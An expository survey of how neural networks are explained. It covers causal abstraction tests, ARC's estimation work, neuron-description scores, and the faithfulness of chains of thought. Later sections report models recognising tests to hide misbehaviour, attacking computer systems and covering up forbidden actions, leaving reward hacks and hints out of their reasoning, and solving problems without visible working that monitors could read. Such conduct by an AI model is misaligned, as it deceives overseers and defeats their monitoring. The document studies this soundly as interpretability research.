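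ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume untested cases resemble tested ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The task is to estimate the share with an even number of prime factors minus the share with an odd number. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers tested, 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. A pollster would estimate a difference of 4 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the two kinds are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so it includes only the surplus of 40 among the tested numbers. Out of a billion, that is practically zero. If this estimate were badly wrong, ARC would expect to find a structural reason and add it to the argument.

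Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation about as long as the network itself, which an estimator can use to predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The first version of the conjecture allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

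In May 2026, ARC reported success for networks with random weights. Its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of the values in each layer in turn, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compares the method with plain sampling, which averages the outputs for randomly drawn inputs. The new method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised it for the hardware.

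Random networks do nothing useful, and ARC acknowledges that the method doesn't yet work for trained networks, which contain patterns from training that the method ignores. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, earlier methods that used the weights of small transformers estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but worse than the best methods that only ran the model. ARC also has no exact definition of "mechanistic" and, according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of how to find structure and pass it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

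### Does a proof show why?

A proof can show that something is true without showing why. Checking all 16.8 million sequences proves how accurate a small transformer is, but doesn't show how the model finds the largest number. An abductive explanation is more informative, because it rules out the features that weren't needed. Hempel and Oppenheim would presumably have accepted it as an explanation, since the refusal follows from the formula and the two facts. But the applicant still wouldn't know how much a missed payment counts, or why.

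Bassan, Huang and Katz cite studies in which sufficient sets of features helped people predict a model's output better than scores for each feature did. One of these studies introduced Anchors, a method that estimates from samples whether a set is sufficient. So the benefit seems to come from the form of the explanation, and these results don't show that a proof adds to it. A proof matters more to an engineer who has to rule out a rare failure than to someone who wants to understand a decision.

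A short proof is more likely to show why a result holds, because it can't check every case and has to rely on some regularity in the model. But Gross and colleagues found the regularities before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, which are meant to help an algorithm make estimates. They may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because they could cover behaviour that has no compact, human-readable explanation. If the approach works, engineers may be able to calculate how often a model will do something catastrophic without being able to explain why.

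## Does finding the mechanism inside a network explain it?

ARC is willing to do without human understanding, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to describe what a network computes in terms that people can follow. They study the computation inside the network, not only the link between its inputs and outputs. The account of how small transformers pick the largest of four numbers is an example. A complete account of this kind gives an algorithm and shows where in the network each step happens.

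A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and the total would be the same. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call an account of a network behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's. They call it explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens in each layer, and they think the field should aim for this.

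### What a mechanistic explanation must contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation is about the network, not the larger system around it | An account based on the reasoning text that a chatbot writes |
| Ontic | It refers only to things that really exist | "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" |
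| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps | "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could contradict | An account that would fit any result |

The explanation of the rod would meet the third condition if it included the fact that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod.

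The model-level condition reflects how the field developed, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone could study a whole system step by step. The condition is limiting in practice because people mostly use systems. A chatbot may search the web, run programs or combine several models, so even a perfect account of one network might not explain what the chatbot did.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Bilal Chughtai and others proposed a mechanism for a model that had learned a mathematical task, and Dashiell Stander and others later proposed one that contradicts it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case and go on to list about a dozen criteria for choosing between explanations, which they take from the philosophy of science. They include accuracy, consistency, and the ability to explain many observations with the same few parts.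 They consider three others the most important for making a choice:

- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that wasn't available when someone proposed the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit new data without making it worse.

They define the last of these with a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

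log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose an account of the adding network includes a special rule for a case that never came up. Deleting the rule lowers k and leaves Acc unchanged, so the account was not hard to vary.

The formula is exact, but using it requires numbers that researchers rarely have. Most descriptions of a network's mechanism don't assign probabilities to data. Complexity could mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description or that of the shortest program that produces it, and these can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure simplicity is still an open question. They compare four methods using a rubric, marking each criterion with a tick, a circle or a cross. Compact proofs do well. Studies of individual circuits, the parts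 of a network that perform a particular task, do badly on unification and general laws because researchers usually study one circuit at a time.

### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This method is based on causal abstraction, a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks, using definitions by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. In the basic version, researchers assign a separate group of units to each variable in the algorithm. Changing a group of units must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

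The usual change is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first calculates s = a + b and then adds c. They also propose that a certain group of units holds s. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 9, and record the values of the units that supposedly hold s. If the proposal is right, they represent 9.
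3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Other proposals about the same units predict other outputs:

| What the units hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

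An output of 12 therefore supports the proposal, but one swap could produce the right output by chance. So researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Networks often spread a value over several units. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and call the sum of the first two s and the third c. One unit holds s + c, another holds s − c, and the network outputs the value of the first. On 1, 2 and 3 the units hold 6 and 0, and on 4, 5 and 9 they hold 18 and 0. If a researcher changes s from 3 to 9 in the first run and keeps c at 3, the output should be 12. Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives 18, and copying the second unit's value leaves the output at 6. But the researcher can convert the two values into s and c, replace the 3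 for s with 9, and convert back. The units then hold 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12.

Researchers call this conversion an alignment map. They usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train it. A program carries out many swaps and adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Training the map makes the method far more useful, but a good match could then come from the map instead of the network.

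### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A separate problem, which arises even without trained maps, is that the field's own tests may accept more than one explanation of a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests allow only one explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is "a or b, but not both", which includes a step that checks whether both inputs are 1. Another is "a without b, or b without a", which has no such step.

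The network was small enough for the team to search it exhaustively in two ways. They began by running each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every unit with a logical operation that fitted its values. They found 535.8 ways on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' steps. Both matched with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

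These totals include more than different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The circuit test is also fairly weak, since it shows that a circuit could do the job alone, not that the full network relies on it. But that weakness doesn't explain the result for interchange interventions, which change values inside the full network.

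As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and under 2% had exactly one match in the second. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

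A function with two binary inputs gives researchers few cases to tell explanations apart, so the problem could be smaller for networks that do more complicated things. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

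Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, made up of its own internal computations. The XOR results are consistent with this, but they show that a researcher could find an explanation that passes the usual tests perfectly and still have no reason to think it is the ideal one.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much a match can depend on the alignment map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and mix the units' values, as in the example with s + c and s − c. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

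- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some set of values would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Since no layer loses information about the input, a map can label the network's state with a, b and c as well as s. Copying s = 9 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 then produces a combination of labels that no real input has, because 1 + 2 is not 9. The map can translate that combination into any state of the network, including one that makes it output 12. The test would therefore succeed even if the network had added b and c first or memorised every answer, because the map does the addition.

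The paper's abstract says that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", but the theorem covers only networks that already perform the task. The evidence about networks that can't perform it comes from experiments. In one, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With a complex enough map, an untrained network with random weights agreed with a proposed algorithm in over 80% of swaps, compared with about half for guessing.

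The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. A short text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. Since these models had learned nothing, the match can't show how they complete such sentences.

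The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For the task with pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

### Can better tests rescue the method?

The obvious remedy is to go back to linear maps, but that requires an assumption about how networks store information, which needs support from outside the test. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also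 sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too. Other researchers have found evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

Researchers can also test the map on new cases. The non-linear maps for Pythia worked on new sentences when the names had appeared during training, but did badly when all the names were new. This suggests that the maps had learned how to produce particular names, not how the model chooses between them. That result is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on familiar names, but failure on new names doesn't prove the algorithm wrong, since the map may have had too few training examples.

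Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than a completely different one. They see more promise in stricter causal tests that require researchers to justify leaving out parts of the network. Such tests would help with the XOR circuits, because a circuit that works alone would no longer qualify if parts outside it also affected the full network's output.

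The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for everything an engineer might do to it, the engineer can use either. But if they differ on which units perform a step, an engineer who wants to change that step has to choose between them, and could test each explanation by removing the units it identifies.

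Some disagreements may only be about the level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough to adjust a model's behaviour, while a safety guarantee needs a finer one. This is a reason to accept several compatible explanations, but it doesn't reconcile accounts that contradict each other at the same level of detail.

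### Describing a single neuron

A smaller task is to describe in words what one unit, or neuron, responds to. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare the ways in which researchers score such descriptions. In their example, six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates only for the first three. The right description is "pet", but whether it wins depends on the score:

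| Description | Activating photos that fit it | Fitting photos that activate the neuron | Photos that do both, out of those that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Perhaps the most common method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet" even though it is too broad. In the second column, "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores, even though they are too narrow. Only the last column, intersection over union, scores "pet" above the other descriptions.

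Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test takes the list of inputs that fit a correct description and randomly removes half of them, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds inputs that don't belong, as if it were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Even correlation failed when it was calculated with a common shortcut that uses only the most strongly activating inputs and a random sample of others. A score that passes both tests may still be unreliable.

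Even a perfect description of this kind covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron does to the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three requirements for calling a pattern of activity a representation of, say, a pet. The pattern has to carry information about whether a pet is present. Removing that information has to make the network worse at its task. Copying the pattern into the network while it processes another input must be able to make the network treat that input as a pet. The scores in the table address only the first requirement, and testing the other two means intervening on the network.

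Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have tried describing larger patterns of activity. The AI company Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate their internal activity into readable text. This could save a lot of work, but a fluent translation can be wrong, just as a description of a single neuron can.

### Full understanding or useful results?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account of a network. That aim assumes that people could understand such an account, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of networks, given enough time and good tools. They don't argue that the assumption is true, and they accept that the field may fail if networks depend heavily on concepts that people can't grasp.

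In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its goal of complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that this goal still seems far out of reach. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tracks its progress with proxy tasks, which have measurable results and are chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress on those problems.

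The team's main evidence comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one understandable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activity and how few items they used. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a better score meant. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from these items would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false.

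Nanda and colleagues also cite a success at Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on its existing tests because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that this simple technique was more effective than complex ones.

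This corrected a seriously misleading result, but it didn't explain how the model recognises a test. The subtraction also only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate either. Nanda and colleagues admit that much of what they propose is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, but they think the name matters less than whether the work helps.

One commenter on the statement argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* grants that pursuing full understanding is slow and uncertain, and hard to defend when safety problems are urgent, but objects to judging interpretability by a chosen practical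 measure. Such a measure can improve for reasons nobody understands, as the accuracy of the alignment maps did in untrained networks. Nanda and colleagues could fairly answer that measures without a practical purpose misled them too.

The statement doesn't rule out the ambitious goal or call for others to abandon it. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had already described the more modest aim of detecting most of the concepts a model is using most of the time and relying on other safety methods for the rest.

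Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks. Over the past year, the team has prioritized work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

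These investigations show that useful work can still aim at explanation. An investigator who asks why a model hid one action has much less to explain than someone who wants to understand the whole network, and may be able to answer without knowing what most of the network does. The answer still has to be more than plausible. If the investigator thinks a certain internal state caused the model to hide its action, changing that state should change what the model does, and the investigator should also check whether other explanations predict the same result.

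## Is a model's written reasoning an explanation of its answer?

An investigator who wants to know why a model hid an action can also read what the model wrote before it acted. Language models can state reasons in ordinary words, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Some models write one only if the user asks them to think step by step, while developers train others, known as reasoning models, to work through problems this way.

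*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds up the three sides and answers 30 cm. Anyone who remembers Pythagoras's theorem can follow this, but it's harder to tell whether the model got to 30 that way.

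### Working and rationalisation

A language model has a limited number of layers to calculate each token, but once it has written an intermediate result, such as "13", it can use that result to calculate later tokens. Written steps can therefore be part of the computation, like a person's working on paper. But the network may also compute an answer before it writes any steps, and then write steps that only rationalise it.

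Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the text. If they replace 13 with 14 and the model answers 31, it was using the number, but if it still answers 30, it didn't need the number. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer.

When a model's answer stays the same after a reasoning step is deleted, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model didn't use the step, because networks often have several ways to reach the same result. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that step originally and reached the answer another way once it was gone.

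Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, it may leave out something else that did. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that influenced the answer. The first condition is odd, because a model that reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately would fail it. The hint experiments test the third condition.

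### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that option for new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and they argued in detail for the wrong answers. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*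 interprets this as evidence against the simplest causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint experiments on reasoning models. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps, some with invented arithmetic, and ended at 4. An analysis of the model's computation indicated that those steps had little effect on the answer.

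*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave one reasoning model 445 logic puzzles with harmful or helpful hints.

| Experiment | Model | How often it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | About 39% |
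| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 7% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | DeepSeek-R1 | Under 2% |

Reasoning models seem more faithful than ordinary ones, but DeepSeek-R1's results range from under 2% to 94.6%. A rate from one experiment therefore shows only how a model treats one kind of hint, not how faithful it is in general.

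*Lie to Me* also reports new hint tests on open-weight models. The hint often appeared in a model's chain of thought but not in the answer that followed. A user who sees only the answer would miss an influence recorded in the chain of thought.

Training can make omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training put pressure on the reasoning text itself. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Lipton warned that tuning explanations until people are satisfied could produce plausible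 but misleading ones, and this looks like an example.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

A planted hint is artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for the problem in ordinary questions. One method is to ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably not reached both answers through those arguments. Reasoning models were generally more faithful here too, but not entirely faithful.

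Arcuschin and colleagues also found chains that contain a mistake the model later corrects without mentioning it. In the triangle problem, a model might calculate the third side as 16 cm and then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, but the model answers 30, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

In another well-known case, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the network combines ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count this as an unfaithful chain of thought. But the model wrote the description after the answer, so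 the description could not have helped to produce the answer. The case is better evidence about a model's accounts of its past behaviour than about the steps it writes while solving a problem.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues think a chain of thought can fail as an explanation partly because a network can take several routes to an answer at once. To divide 24 by 3, it may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division, all at the same time. A chain of thought has to present steps in a single order, and usually describes only one route. They conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that people shouldn't rely on it as an explanation without further checks. Their conclusion is milder than their title, because they still recommend using chains of thought to communicate.

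Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave three small models hints and found that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it. In one of their other tests, they replaced each of these chains with three dots. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so by this test the chains had affected the answer.

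They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this probability came close to 0.9 with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with k as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would do about as well (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava answer that chance alone would have raised the probability similarly for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models it rose little for hints hidden in the formatting of the prompt. But those models may just rarely mention such hints.

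Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question x and chain c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the chain that the model wrote in response to it. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p(x, c) is 10%. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the old chain raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If using the new chain with the old question raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's hint in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor.

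This shows that the chains passed on part of the hint's influence, and so were more than rationalisations, but not that they were good explanations. Someone who reads a chain that doesn't mention the hint sees arguments for C and doesn't learn that the model would have argued for A if nobody had mentioned a professor. Explanations always leave things out, and Barez and colleagues don't demand a record of every internal step, but a remark that changed the answer is what a reader would most want to know about.

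Zaman and Srivastava also admit that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. It found only 31% of them, so some of the chains of thought counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. They repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got similar results.

### When a model has to write the steps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that readers should not take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and asking whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor the model.

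We can learn little from the hint experiments about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any working, so it doesn't need its chain of thought. If a problem takes thirty steps and the model fails whenever it can't write them down, the answer probably depends on results in the written steps. Barez and colleagues grant that on hard tasks the chain may be part of the model's computation, and they conclude that people should judge faithfulness task by task.

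Even then, a model could need to write something, but not those particular words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Jacob Pfau and others in which models solved problems they had failed once they could write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The extra tokens let the network do more computation. To show that a chain of thought explains the answer to a hard problem, researchers would still have to change individual steps and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

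METR's argument also applies to fewer problems as models get better at solving them without written reasoning. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), says the report found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes at most. In the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties oversight relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

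*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and others at OpenAI, 2026) helps to explain the trend. Models can do more without a chain of thought if their first stage of training has made them better at predicting text, or if developers change the network's design in certain ways. Developers already want better prediction, because models that predict text better tend to be better overall. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better prediction lets models do more without a chain of thought. It also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it writes a token.

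Wang and colleagues also found that later training can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain when told to. They call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

Suppose a model writes out a solution to a problem that would take a student 20 minutes. With the earlier models, a reader had some reason to think that the written steps produced the answer, because the model couldn't have solved the problem without them. GPT-6 Astra can. It may still use the steps when it writes them, but a reader can no longer infer this from the difficulty of the problem.

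### Plain language and faithfulness

Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought present them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher for papers on medicine (16 of 42) and on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27). A chain of thought is interpretable in the sense that people can read it, but the claim that it shows them how the model reached its decision needs separate evidence.

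Readable reasons can be valuable even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but generates a justification from textbook medicine. A doctor can check this justification and may rightly accept the diagnosis, even though the text doesn't explain why the model gave it. But the text will mislead her if she uses it to judge whether the model will be right about the next patient, who resembles nobody in the training data.

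A chain of thought is free of the needless notation that makes an author's claims hard to see, but its sentences are mostly about the subject matter, not the model. For example, a reader can check "The third side is 13 cm" with Pythagoras's theorem, because it is a claim about a triangle. "The model answered 30 because it had calculated 13" is a claim about the network, and however plainly the model writes, testing that claim requires changing the 13 and seeing what happens to the answer.

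## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

A chain of thought has steps that someone can alter to test it. Most explanations of models are instead sets of scores or coloured maps, and it is less clear what result would prove one wrong. Researchers have proposed many tests for these, but they disagree about the tests as well as the explanations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, from whether it is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. For example, developers can train a second program to write explanations by using ones that people wrote. Its output will probably sound sensible, but nothing in this training makes it match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg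 think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a model about whether someone will reoffend, because the judge will take the text for the model's real reasoning.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder because there is usually no answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't provide one, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also can't use the parts of the input that a person would have relied on as the key. If a hospital model mistakes a scar for a tumour, a faithful explanation should highlight the scar, but researchers who used a doctor's judgment as the key would mark that as an error.

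Researchers therefore check for properties that they think a faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these checks, which they set out without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

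All three assumptions can be false. Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, and the effect of having a guarantor can depend on whether the applicant also has savings. So when an explanation fails a test, the assumption may be wrong rather than the explanation.

### The dispute over attention

Many networks that process language use attention. In a simple version, the network computes a list of numbers for each word in a text, and attention gives the words weights that add up to 1. The network then bases its prediction on the weighted average of the lists. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the prediction.

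Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a model's output. They used networks that read a text in both directions, so that the numbers for one word also depend on the other words. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when they left the word out. The rank correlation between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for messages about baseball or hockey. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both tasks.

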